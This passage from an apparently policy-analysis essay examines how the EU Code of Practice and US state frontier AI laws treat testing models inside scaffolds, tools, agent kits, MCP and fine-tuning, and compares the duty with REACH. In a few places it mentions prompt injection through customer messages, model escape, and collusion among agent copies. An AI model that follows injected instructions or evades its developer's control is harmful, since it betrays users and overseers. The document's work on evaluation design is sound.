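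The laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws cover developers based outside the three states if users there have access to the model. Only a handful of models now exceed the 10^26 threshold, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

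The central duty is to assess *catastrophic risk*. California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several listed dangers, such as help with making weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. The word "foreseeable" has a similar function to "reasonably foreseeable" in EU product law, but it describes the risk and does not tell a developer which systems to examine.

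SB 53 takes account of what others do with a model. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It also excludes harm from a model in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially to that harm, which resembles the component defence in the EU's Product Liability Directive. The exclusion would not help the provider if fifty copies of a model running in other software planned and carried out an attack on a power grid, but it probably would if the model had only translated the attackers' emails.

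Neither provision creates a duty to test the combination. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, but the statutes leave the choice of scaffolds, tools and budgets for those assessments to the framework. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as regulating how companies build and govern the most powerful systems, "not how businesses use them downstream". The software firm behind B has no duty under these laws unless it trains a frontier model itself, so they may not require anyone in the three states to test B.

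The Illinois bill also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026). According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the report lists the model's intended uses and general restrictions on its use, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. A customer who connects the model to a command line has not modified it in the ordinary sense, but a provider that adds the same tool to its own product might have to decide whether that counts as a substantial modification. The Code avoids this problem because its update rule covers tools and integrations as well as changes to the model.

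Illinois will also require large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. DLA Piper (2026) reports that no other US AI law contains such a requirement. It also reports that two members of Congress have circulated a discussion draft under which the federal government would license auditing organisations, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the Illinois law, so the audit's usefulness for integrations depends heavily on what the developer's framework promises. If the framework promises that evaluators will use the best available scaffolds, an auditor could check whether they did, but a promise of "appropriate scaffolding" leaves much less to check.

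Developers have an incentive to keep their strongest promises out of the framework that state law requires, because a state regulator could more easily enforce promises made in that document. OpenAI commits to the best available scaffolds in its Preparedness Framework, while its Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its framework under California law, refers more generally to "state-of-the-art evaluations". OpenAI states that the two documents together describe its practices, and there are ordinary reasons for keeping them separate. For example, the Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold for severe harm, starting at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

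### Meeting the state laws and falling short of the Code

Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that it will test for cyber offence by asking the model questions in a plain chat window. It follows this method, publishes the results, reports incidents on time and passes its Illinois audit. A regulator could object that the developer missed a foreseeable risk by leaving obvious tools out of the assessment. The developer could reply that it published its method and followed it, and the statutes prescribe no test set-up that the regulator could cite in response. The same assessment would fail under the Code, because it would reflect neither how a capable attacker would use the model nor the model's expected use.

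The developer could also fall short without choosing a weak test. If it assesses the model properly before release and then learns that thousands of customers are using C, the state laws do not require a new transparency report as long as the model stays substantially the same. The Code, however, may require an updated Model Report. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is below the threshold in all three states, so its developer could have duties under the Code and none under the state laws.

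Harmful manipulation is another gap, because a model that helps to distort an election may cause no deaths or property damage and so will often fall outside the state definitions of catastrophe. The Code requires every Signatory to assess this risk. OpenAI includes it in the Frontier Governance Framework but describes its approach as exploratory, and argues that measures such as monitoring after release may address the risk better than evaluating the model beforehand. Microsoft's similar argument did not persuade the Code's drafters, and Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art model evaluations as part of the assessment. OpenAI's approach is therefore unlikely to cause it problems in California, but the AI Office could reasonably ask for more.

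## Choosing which integrations to test when they cannot all be tested

A provider that agrees to test its model with scaffolds and tools soon has more combinations than it can run. Suppose it wants to cover five scaffolds, six optional tools, four permission levels (from read-only access to acting without approval), three token budgets and three team sizes (1, 10 and 50 copies of the model). Each tool can be on or off, so the number of configurations is:

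5 × 2^6 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 11,520

With 50 tasks, 20 runs of each task and an average price of $2 a run, testing one configuration costs $2,000 and testing the whole set costs about $23 million. A price of $2 a run is realistic for a single agent. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of nine agent benchmarks at more than $47,000, or about $1.60 a run if that figure covers the 29,923 runs analysed. A run with 50 copies of an agent working together would cost much more.

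Testing for one risk would cost $23 million, which the largest providers could afford once. Every Signatory must assess four risks, however, and each needs different tasks, so the total would be about $92 million for each model. A seventh tool would double that. Evaluators would also have to check 11.5 million transcripts per risk for faults. Providers therefore have to choose which integrations to test, and the Code gives them no method for choosing.

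### What the chosen tests have to represent

Whichever integrations a provider tests, Appendix 3 of the Code requires the evaluations to have external validity. According to the glossary reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this means they must be "suitably calibrated for results to be used as a proxy" for the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider can show this by documenting how diverse the test environment is, as well as how the test differs from real use. Twenty varied configurations should therefore count for more than twenty versions of one coding agent, although the glossary sets no minimum.

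Evaluations must also have internal validity, meaning that a result is accurate within the test itself. The glossary's examples of evidence for this include rerunning a test in different environments and varying its individual parts. A provider that switches one tool off and repeats the test gathers both kinds of evidence. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), of the research organisation RAND, had proposed four goals for EU evaluations: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. The final Code requires the first three.

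A test may fail to represent real use because its token budget is too low or its scaffold is unsuitable. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also describes barriers that stop every agent, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out software. If a customer's staff solve the CAPTCHAs themselves, a low score on a test that includes them is weak evidence about that customer's agent.

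It helps to separate what a test varies from what it keeps fixed. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics problems, distinguishes six factors, including the task, the material the agent starts with and its tools. It records other conditions, such as cost limits and the software environment, and keeps them fixed unless a test is designed to change them.

### More tasks or more scaffolds

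Hardy and colleagues studied how an evaluator should divide a limited budget. They used results from 22 agent benchmarks to estimate *reliability*, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far measured differences between models reflect lasting differences. For one benchmark with *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, their formula is:

reliability = *V* / (*V* + *V*_task/*t* + *V*_scaffold/*s* + *V*_rest/(*t* × *s*))

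*V* is the variance of the lasting differences between models. *V*_task and *V*_scaffold measure how much the models' relative performance shifts from task to task and from scaffold to scaffold, and *V*_rest measures all other variation. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but does not change *V*_scaffold/*s*. If *V* and *V*_scaffold are equal, an evaluator with one scaffold cannot raise reliability above 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, however many tasks it adds. With four scaffolds, the limit is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

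In their data, adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to only 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks helped much more, raising projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark, costing $8,144, would have been enough to reach 0.71 and saved 83% of the full cost.

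In the invented case, this suggests that 1,000 runs per configuration is too many for a first look. With 20 tasks and 5 runs of each, a configuration costs $200, so the same money covers ten times as many configurations. The smaller test still shows large differences in ability, but it often misses rare behaviour. Something that happens in 1% of runs would not appear in 100 runs more than a third of the time.

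Hardy and colleagues mostly asked whether benchmarks rank models correctly, while a provider under the Code usually has to decide whether one model is above a threshold. That is harder, because they found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark. Their estimates are also uncertain, since each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, for example, the 95% interval for how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

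Complete systems were much easier to rank than models alone. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for a fixed pairing of model and scaffold, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for the model alone. A provider that tests integration A, its own coding agent, exactly as it ships can therefore compare it with other complete agents fairly confidently, but cannot assume that the model will rank the same inside integration B, a customer's support assistant.

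### Testing the most permissive configuration

The cheapest approach is to test the model with every setting at its maximum and treat the result as an upper bound. The five scaffolds have no natural order from weak to strong, so the provider would test each one with all six tools, the widest permissions, the largest budget and fifty copies. Testing these five configurations would cost $10,000.

The method assumes that adding an affordance never lowers the measured risk. This is plausible in principle because a model can ignore tools it does not need, but extra tools can also distract it. In the Vercel case, an agent did better after 13 of its 15 tools were removed. More elaborate or expensive set-ups are not reliably stronger either. In Starace's experiment, the cheapest combination of model and scaffold was also the most accurate on the harder questions.

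Suppose the provider needs stronger safeguards once a model scores 30% on a set of hacking tasks. The model scores 22% with all six tools but 34% with only a command line, because it no longer wastes steps on web searches. Testing only with all six tools, which was supposed to give an upper bound, would miss the dangerous case. Repeating the test with each tool removed in turn would partly address this, but would add 30 configurations and bring the total cost to $70,000. It would still miss this failure if the model improved only after losing several tools.

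The assumption is even weaker for propensities. A model might issue refunds carefully when it acts alone, but propose doubtful ones when it is told a person will check them. If the person approves most requests without reading them, the integration with fewer permissions could be riskier.

A high score in the permissive configuration is still useful because it shows that the danger exists in at least one setup. But it does not show which customers are exposed, and a provider that acted on it alone might restrict B because of tools that B does not have.

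### Sampling by use

A provider can instead choose configurations in proportion to how often people use them. If two-thirds of sessions run in simple coding agents, two-thirds of the tests do too. This method produces a fair estimate of what happens in an average session and follows the Code's expected-use minimum quite closely. It requires usage data, which before release can come only from earlier or similar models.

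The assumption is that harm is spread roughly as use is. Take a configuration that accounts for 0.1% of sessions. If the provider draws 100 configurations at random, weighted by use, the chance of including this one is:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If sessions in that configuration cause 500 times as much harm on average as other sessions, the configuration accounts for a third of all the harm, yet the provider will probably never test it. Integration C, which runs fifty copies of a model together, could easily be such a case.

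The provider can reduce the problem by oversampling: testing rare but worrying configurations more often than their use would justify, then weighting the results by actual use when estimating the total. But it has to suspect in advance which configurations are worrying. Weighting by ordinary use also cannot satisfy the Code's misuse minimum, because a criminal gang will look for the configuration that works best for an attack, however few people use it.

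### Grouping by affordance

Another approach is to group integrations by what they let the model do, and test one from each group. One group might contain systems that only read data, while other groups contain systems that change records, run code, spend money, control machines or coordinate many copies of the model. The chosen system is a *reference integration*, a test configuration that represents the rest of its group. Six reference integrations cost $12,000.

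*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) similarly reduces the work of testing how agents use tools. A language model first lists abstract patterns of unsafe tool use, involving chains of tool calls of different lengths, and then turns them into concrete tests. There are far fewer patterns than possible tests. The method also varies the user's job and business, so one pattern might become a test in which a finance chief runs a start-up's payroll.

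Grouping integrations by their affordances can mislead a provider, because systems with the same affordances don't always carry similar risk. Two support assistants may both have an order database and a refund tool, but the first one's scaffold marks the customer's message as untrusted text, while the second one's pastes it in beside the shop's own instructions. Instructions hidden in the message might succeed in 0.1% of runs with the first assistant and 3% with the second. A provider that tested only the first would then underestimate the attack's success rate on the second by a factor of 30.

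Some evidence suggests that this kind of difference is common. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a small comparison of three models in four scaffolds, also attributes more of the variation in scores to the scaffold than to the model.

The provider can check its groups by testing a second, deliberately different member of each. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the group is too broad and the provider should split it. The check doubles the cost to $24,000, which is still a small sum. Kapoor and colleagues used a comparable design in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For most benchmarks, they ran one scaffold made for the task and one general scaffold that was the same across benchmarks.

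Grouping integrations only by their tools can also miss harms that arise among several agents. *FLARE* (2026), a method for testing multi-agent systems, found four failures in which agents broke the speaking order that their relationships required, which cannot happen with a single agent. These were software faults, much less serious than a systemic risk, but collusion and errors that spread from one copy of a model to the next also require more than one agent. A provider that tests every tool with only one copy of the model therefore has no evidence about these harms.

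### Covering every pair of settings

For decades, software testers have faced more combinations than they can test. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give a small example with two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings. Those tests miss some three-way combinations, such as Windows with an Intel processor and the newer protocol.

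Testers call such a set a *covering array*. The number of tests this saves grows quickly with the number of settings. *FairSense* (2025), a method for studying the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, covers every pair among ten on-off settings with 12 configurations instead of all 1,024.

The invented provider can vary ten factors: the scaffold, the six tools, the permission level, the budget and the team size. These produce 323 pairs of settings, and each configuration covers 45 of them. Covering every pair takes at least 20 configurations, because each of the five scaffolds must be tested with each of the four permission levels. At $2,000 each, 20 configurations would cost $40,000.

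The method assumes that failures depend on one or two settings, which is often true of ordinary software. According to NIST, the US standards institute, one or two factors cause most failures, and no known failure has involved more than six. In a web server that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, about 40% of failures depended on a single setting and another 30% on a pair. Testing every pair could therefore have missed the remaining 30% or so.

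Suppose a harm needs fifty copies, a shared message board and permission to act without approval. The board can be on or off, and there are four permission levels and three team sizes, which makes 24 combinations. An array of 20 configurations must leave out at least four of them, and the dangerous one may be among the four. The provider can cover larger combinations at a higher price:

| What the array covers | Fewest possible configurations | Cost |
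|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 20 | $40,000 |
| Every triple | 60 | $120,000 |
| Every set of four | 180 | $360,000 |
| Every set of six | 720 | $1.44 million |
| Everything | 11,520 | $23 million |

Real arrays are often somewhat larger than these minimums. NIST regards coverage of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive" within reason, because several studies found that it detected every fault that full testing did. Even six-way coverage would require the provider to run only about a sixteenth of the full set of tests.

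NIST's finding may not apply to agents. A conventional program usually fails every time the wrong settings are combined, while an agent may fail only sometimes. If a combination makes a model misbehave on one task in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs of that task will miss it. An agent's behaviour also depends on more than its settings, because the wording of a request can matter as much as the tools. *STELLAR* (2026) tests language model applications by searching for inputs that make them fail. It describes full coverage of its input features as infeasible and uses four-way combinations only as a baseline.

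None of the four methods is safe to rely on alone, but they have different weaknesses and are cheap enough to combine. A budget of $200,000 would pay for testing 100 configurations. The provider could spend 35 on the permissive set with tools removed in turn, 25 on an array of pairs, and 12 on reference integrations with a second member for each group. It could use the remaining 28 to follow up surprises, such as a pair of settings that produces much worse behavior than either does alone. Usage data would help it choose the reference integrations and weight the results. This plan would be weakest for large teams of agents, because most of their dangerous combinations probably involve more than two settings. The provider should therefore give them a large share of the 28.

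### How REACH limits what a manufacturer must foresee

All of these methods require the provider to guess what other people will build. REACH, the chemicals regulation the EU adopted in 2006, deals with a similar problem by making customers share the work. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it. From 10 tonnes a year, the company must also carry out a chemical safety assessment. If the substance is hazardous in one of the listed ways, the assessment must cover exposure in all its *identified uses*.

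Under REACH, the EU chemicals regulation, an identified use is one that somebody in the supply chain intends, or that a direct customer has made known in writing (EUR-Lex, 2015). For each identified use, the manufacturer describes an *exposure scenario*, meaning the working conditions and protective measures under which people can use the substance safely. One scenario may cover several uses, so REACH allows a form of grouping.

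Suppose a manufacturer sells a hazardous solvent for cleaning metal in closed machines, and a furniture maker wants to spray it. Under REACH Online's *Article 37*, the furniture maker has a right to tell its supplier about this use, with enough detail for an assessment. The supplier must then assess spraying before the next delivery or within a month of the request, whichever is later. If it cannot support the use for health or environmental reasons, it must explain why in writing to the customer and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). If it finds the assessment uneconomical, it should not supply the solvent for spraying, according to the Chemical Industries Association's *Uses and Exposure Scenarios*.

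A customer that goes ahead with a use outside the scenario must write its own safety report. *Downstream Users*, from the Irish regulator HSA, says the customer has six months to notify ECHA and twelve to finish the report. Customers that use less than a tonne a year are exempt from the report but must still control the risks. The regulation's recitals, as reproduced by REACH Online, call this arrangement a "chain of responsibilities".

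Customers have the right to declare a use, but the supplier may still not cover it. ECHA's *Overview on downstream user reports* counts 1,132 reports from 422 companies and other bodies between May 2011 and December 2018. The most common reason for customers to do their own assessment, given 1,076 times, was that the supplier had not covered a use the customer had declared. The burden of communicating along the supply chain was given as a reason 183 times, and business secrets 44 times. For the whole of European industry, 422 is a small number, which may mean that suppliers cover nearly every use or that many customers do not report.

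ECHA's *Five years on* (2026) finds steady progress in managing chemicals between 2021 and 2025, but a Council of the EU document still describes a "significant compliance gap", particularly for imports.

### A similar scheme for models

For models, the equivalent of an exposure scenario would be a published list of tested conditions. A provider might state that it had tested customer support assistants that could read a database and issue refunds of up to €100, with no more than ten copies working together. Under the Code, providers must already explain their integration assumptions to the AI Office, so the main change would be giving customers those assumptions in a form they can check against their own systems.

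The software firm behind B could then see that its assistant was covered. If the firm added a command line, it would have to declare the change and wait for the provider, or assess the new risks itself. Integration A would be the provider's own intended use. For C, the people who run the framework would have the duty, since its developer supplies no model.

A scheme modelled on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, would need new law. REACH binds suppliers' customers directly, but neither the AI Act nor the Code requires an ordinary downstream provider to assess systemic risks, and the Code's drafters abandoned their attempt to impose tests through licences. The scheme would also need a threshold to exempt small users. REACH sets its threshold in tonnes, which have no obvious equivalent for AI models. A monthly token count is easy to measure, but a successful cyberattack may need few tokens.

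The comparison with chemicals is weakest on four points, one of which is how customers can rely on the supplier's assessment. REACH lets a customer skip its own report if it applies at least the protective conditions in the supplier's exposure scenario. That works when more ventilation reliably reduces exposure. Giving a model fewer tools or a smaller budget will often reduce the risk, but the Vercel case shows that a model can perform better with fewer tools. A customer could therefore stay within the published limits and still have a more dangerous system than the one the provider tested.

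REACH also depends on customers being willing to tell their suppliers what they do. A criminal gang will not, and someone who downloads a model's parameters may have no supplier to tell. The scheme could therefore do some of the work required by the expected-use minimum, but none of the work required by the misuse minimum.

A one-year deadline for assessment suits factories, but a customer can connect a new tool to a model in an afternoon. A year is far too long to wait for an assessment of an agent that can attack computer networks.

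The most serious difficulty is that each customer would assess only its own system. A thousand shops could each correctly decide that a leak from their own support assistant would do limited damage, even though one message could expose the customers of all of them. Only the provider, or a firm that supplies the same assistant to all the shops, can assess the combined risk.

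## Agent kits and tool protocols as evidence of expected use

A provider can foresee some of what its customers will build because it often supplies the tools they use. The largest providers publish software, tools and worked examples for turning a model into an agent. Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, integrations that are "planned or considered" help define the expected use that tests must match. This published material could therefore be evidence against a provider that tested its model only in a chat window. The strength of that evidence depends on what the provider published.

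### What providers supply to builders

An *agent kit* is a software library or visual editor with a ready-made scaffold. The builder writes the instructions, chooses the tools and decides which actions need a person's approval. The kit then runs the loop of tool requests and results. Some kits also let one agent start other agents.

*Hosted tools* run on the provider's own servers. With hosted code execution, the model writes a program, and the provider runs it in an isolated environment and returns the output to the model. The builder may only have to change a setting. *Computer use* lets a model operate software made for people. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a click or some typing, and the scaffold performs it and sends a new screenshot.

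A *connector directory* lists ready-made links to outside services, such as email or a customer database. The user picks a service and signs in. The provider decides which services appear in its directory.

### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common protocol, developers need a separate connection for every pairing of application and tool, so 10 applications and 50 tools would need up to 500 connections. If all of them follow one protocol, each needs only one connection to it, or 60 in total.

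Anthropic released such a standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of the protocol's security risks, describes how it works. The *host*, which is the application that contains the model, connects to one or more *servers*, which are programs that offer tools. Each server sends the names and descriptions of its tools, and the host adds them to the model's input. When the model requests a tool, the server runs it and returns the result. If the software firm behind integration B, the support assistant, wrote an MCP server for its order database, any other MCP host could use that server.

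An MCP server can also run on the user's own computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper about finding unauthorised agents on company computers, points out that a local server has the permissions of the user's account. A tool whose name suggests a narrow function may therefore have access to every file the user can open.

Anthropic no longer owns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), having donated it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the non-profit Linux Foundation. The foundation's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while MCP's maintainers still control its technical direction, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog. The Agentic AI Foundation has since announced 97 new members. The maintainers plan to release a new version every six months, with the next due on 30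 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

Use of the protocol has grown quickly. When Anthropic donated it, its software kits had more than 97 million downloads a month, and there were 10,000 active servers. The Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported that by 28 July 2026, monthly downloads of the main kits were close to half a billion, and the Python and TypeScript versions had each passed a billion in total. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure, more than 400 million a month, and describes it as a fourfold increase that year. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often download the same package each time they rebuild a program, but they are still good evidence that connecting models to outside tools has become ordinary.

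### How companies build agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best public survey of finished agents. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents, selected from 95 candidates, and records 45 pieces of public information about each as of 31 December 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five operated a web browser or a device, and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks.

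Almost all of the agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only those three companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Twenty of the 30 agents supported MCP, including 12 of the 13 business platforms.

Public evidence of safety testing was much rarer. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had system cards specific to the agent: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, these were also the only ones of the 13 most autonomous agents to disclose agentic safety evaluations.

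All four cards come from companies that also make the underlying model, so no company in the survey that built on someone else's model had published one. Four is a generous count, because the Index's entry for Claude Code cites the system card of a model, Claude Opus 4.5, though that card has a section on the misuse of agents.

These figures measure what companies publish, and some companies may test their agents without saying so. Staufer and colleagues asked every company to correct its entry, but only four gave substantive comments. The Index also leaves out small and single-purpose agents, so it may not represent systems like B.

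The dependence on three model families both strengthens and weakens the case for testing by providers. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer warns that a decline in one model's safety could affect hundreds of agents, but also sees an opportunity for safety evaluation. Three companies could find weaknesses that matter to most of the market. However, Staufer and colleagues also argue that evaluators cannot easily design valid agent tests at the model level without knowing which tools an agent has and how much it does on its own. A provider's published kits and examples supply some of that information.

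### Grading the evidence

A published agent kit shows that the provider considered agents in general, but not that it considered any particular agent. The Code does not grade such evidence, but it requires tests to match a use context "informed by" integrations, which allows for closer or looser matches. The stronger the evidence that a provider expected a particular system, the more closely its tests should resemble that system.

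| What the provider has done | What it has considered | What its tests should reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Released its own agent product | One exact combination of scaffold, tools and permissions | The product as customers receive it |
| Published a worked example | A design, with its default settings | The example as published |
| Listed a connector | Use of the model with one service | The kind of access that the connector gives |
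| Supported an open protocol | Use of outside tools in general | A few different kinds of tool |
| Only let an outsider's framework call the model | No particular integration | Nothing, on this evidence alone |

Integration A, the provider's own coding agent, is in the first row, and nobody could seriously dispute that the provider planned it.

A provider's documentation may show that it considered a particular integration. Suppose the documentation shows builders how to make a support assistant with an order database and a refund tool. Somebody at the provider designed that example, which suggests the provider considered this use, even if the tutorial was meant to teach a technique and the provider had no plans for such a product. Builders also tend to copy examples whole. If this one places the shopper's message beside the shop's own instructions without marking it as untrusted, many shops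 could inherit the same weakness.

B would be hard to dismiss as unusual even without the tutorial. Nannini and colleagues list customer service as a common type of agent, and looking up orders and processing refunds are among its typical actions.

Connectors are weaker evidence of expected use because the danger often comes from combining them. An email connector lets strangers put text in front of the model, and a payment connector lets the model send money. With both, a stranger can email the model a request for payment. A directory of 200 connectors contains 19,900 pairs, and the provider has probably thought about very few of them. It can reasonably group the connectors by what they allow, then test the combinations of groups that are dangerous.

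Support for an open protocol is even weaker evidence about particular systems, though support for its optional features can be evidence of kinds of use. For example, a provider that builds support for Tasks, an MCP extension for long-running work, into its products has considered agents that work for long periods, so its tests should include long runs. The nearest precedent in product law is Honda's duty to monitor accessories for which it had provided mounting points. That duty did not include testing each accessory in advance.

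A kit fixes the scaffold but leaves most of the tools open, so it belongs in more than one row. It is strong evidence about how the agent's loop runs, what the agent remembers and when it asks for approval. In six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied, including OpenAI's AgentKit and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an event such as a new email can start an agent that then works without a person. A provider that offers this feature has considered unattended use, so a test in which somebody approves every step would not match that use. If a kit lets one agent start others, the provider has also considered groups of agents, although it may have considered groups of five and not fifty.

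Integration C, the outsider's framework that runs fifty copies of a model, is in the last row. It calls the model through the same interface as any other program, so the connection is not evidence of the provider's plans. The provider may still have to account for C because it knows that people use C with a similar model, or because attackers could use C. The evidence also becomes stronger if the provider helps, for instance with a guide on its website to connecting C, which would be a worked example.

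### Whether a general protocol identifies any integration

Providers can reasonably argue that supporting MCP does not make every MCP integration foreseeable, because the protocol can attach any tool and supporting it does not indicate which ones will be used. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that an agent may query several servers and choose any of the tools they offer.

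The wording of Appendix 3.2 partly supports this reply, because "integrations into AI systems" most naturally means particular integrations, and no provider has considered all 10,000 servers. But the reply does not justify testing without tools. The appendix gives "tool access" as an example of what a test must match, and a provider can match a kind of access, such as permission to change records, without knowing which product customers will connect.

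The reply also applies only to what a provider plans or considers. The appendix separately covers known integrations of similar models, and a provider that runs its models on its own servers can learn a lot about these. A model normally needs a tool's name and description in its input to choose that tool, and the input passes through the provider's servers. The provider of an established model therefore already has descriptions of many of the tools that customers have attached to it.

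A provider may hold this data without knowing what is in it, and contracts or privacy law may restrict how it examines the data. Some analysis is clearly possible, since Anthropic has studied millions of interactions from its public interface and Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering made up nearly half of the agents' tool calls through the public interface. A provider that can sort tool calls by industry can probably also sort them by whether they read data, change records or spend money.

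There are three gaps in what the provider sees. It sees nothing if customers download the model's parameters and run it themselves. It may see less if a scaffold keeps some tool descriptions and results out of the model's input, which MCP permits. And a tool's description may not reveal its reach. The July 2026 version of MCP requires each request to include the tool's name and the application's identity, but the request goes to the tool's server, so the company that runs a payment tool may know better than the model provider which agents are using it.

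Customers cannot fill all of these gaps, because they do not always know which agents their staff have installed. *Detecting Shadow AI* evaluates a detector that looks for agents' settings files on company computers. The detector's catalogue covers only the files in a user's profile, so it misses servers a developer has set up inside a single project.

Public sources can help show expected use, even for a provider with no earlier model. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) searched GitHub, the Smithery registry and two published lists for MCP servers, and used downloads as a rough measure of use. The GitHub search alone contributed 16,956 servers. *Detecting Shadow AI* summarises the results for 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The share of use that went to "action" tools, which change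 something outside the model, rose from 27% to 65%.

The last figure matters most for test design because a provider that tested its model with only search and reading tools would have matched most use at the start of that period, but only about a third by the end.

The estimates for software development, 90% of downloads and nearly half of tool calls, differ partly because programmers are more likely than other users to download and install a server themselves. A provider that based its tests on download counts would probably run too many coding tests and too few tests of systems like B. Neither figure shows which tools people combine or what permissions they grant. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes developers' use of MCP servers in practice as under-studied.

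### Whether the duty discourages safe designs

A second objection is that providers may publish fewer examples if publishing one creates a duty to test it. Customers would then design their own scaffolds, many of them worse than what the provider would have offered.

The price of testing is unlikely to discourage providers from publishing designs. At the earlier example's price of $2,000 for each configuration and risk, testing one published design for all four mandatory risks would cost $8,000, which is very little for a company that earns money whenever customers use the design. Time is a more serious obstacle, because a provider may want to change its documentation every week, much more often than it can run a full evaluation. But the test only has to be equivalent to the expected use, so a new one should be necessary only when a change affects the risk, such as adding a command line to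 an example or removing an approval step.

Not publishing would also reduce the provider's duty less than it might expect. If it removed its tutorial for support assistants, customers would keep building them and the provider would still know, so the assistants would remain part of the expected use context as known integrations of a similar model. Publication adds most to the duty when nobody has built the design yet. The objection is serious in that case, because a provider might hold back a safer way of coordinating fifty agents if publishing it meant having to test groups of that size first.

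However, the examples of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1 of the Code include tools that help other companies reduce systemic risk and techniques for making groups of agents safer. A provider could therefore present a well-designed kit as part of its case for releasing the model. It would have to test the kit, because Appendix 3.3 requires evaluations of a mitigation's effectiveness in proportion to how much the release decision depends on it.

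A kit's safety features reduce risk only if builders use them. Staufer and colleagues found that platforms for building agents, including AgentKit, generally offered guardrails as optional modules and gave little information about built-in protections. A provider that tested its kit with every guardrail on would learn only how agents behave when builders enable all of them. To match expected use, it should also test the default settings and at least one version with the optional guardrails off.

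The AI Office could reduce the remaining disincentive by accepting, in its guidance, a published and tested design as a reference integration for customers' systems that stay close to it. Publishing would then save the provider from testing each system separately, and customers would have a reason to keep the default settings. The guidance would need to define "close" by what the system can do, since a customer can add a payment tool to an approved design with a single line of code.

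## Fine-tuning by customers through the provider's interface

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, unlike adding a tool or a scaffold, and some providers sell it as a service. The software firm behind integration B, the support assistant, might upload 5,000 old conversations in which its staff handled refunds well, to teach the model their tone and rules. The firm would then have a private version of the model, which the provider's evaluators did not see when they tested the original for release.

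### What goes in and what comes out

The customer prepares a file of examples, each containing an input and the answer the model should give. The provider checks the file, usually with automatic filters, and trains the model on it. The customer receives a name for its private version and calls that version through the same interface as the standard one. The parameters stay on the host's computers.

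The host does not need a full copy of the model for every customer. A common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition called an adapter. If *W* is one of the model's large tables of numbers, the customer's version uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two smaller tables. A *W* with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns holds 100 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter for that table holds 2 × 10,000 × 16 = 320,000 numbers.

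An adapter consists of trained parameters, so under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition it would be part of the model, not the system. Microsoft's argument that a provider's duties should stop at the model layer therefore gives little reason to exclude customer fine-tuning from those duties.

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023 and GPT-4o a year later. Google and Microsoft have offered similar services on their cloud platforms, and Amazon's Bedrock platform added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in November 2024. When OpenAI launched its services, it described several checks: automatic moderation of the training data, safety tests of the fine-tuned models and monitoring of their use. Companies add models to these services and withdraw them, so providers need to assess separately for each release whether customers are likely to be able to fine-tune it. For example, offering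 Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, was not evidence that Anthropic planned to offer the largest.

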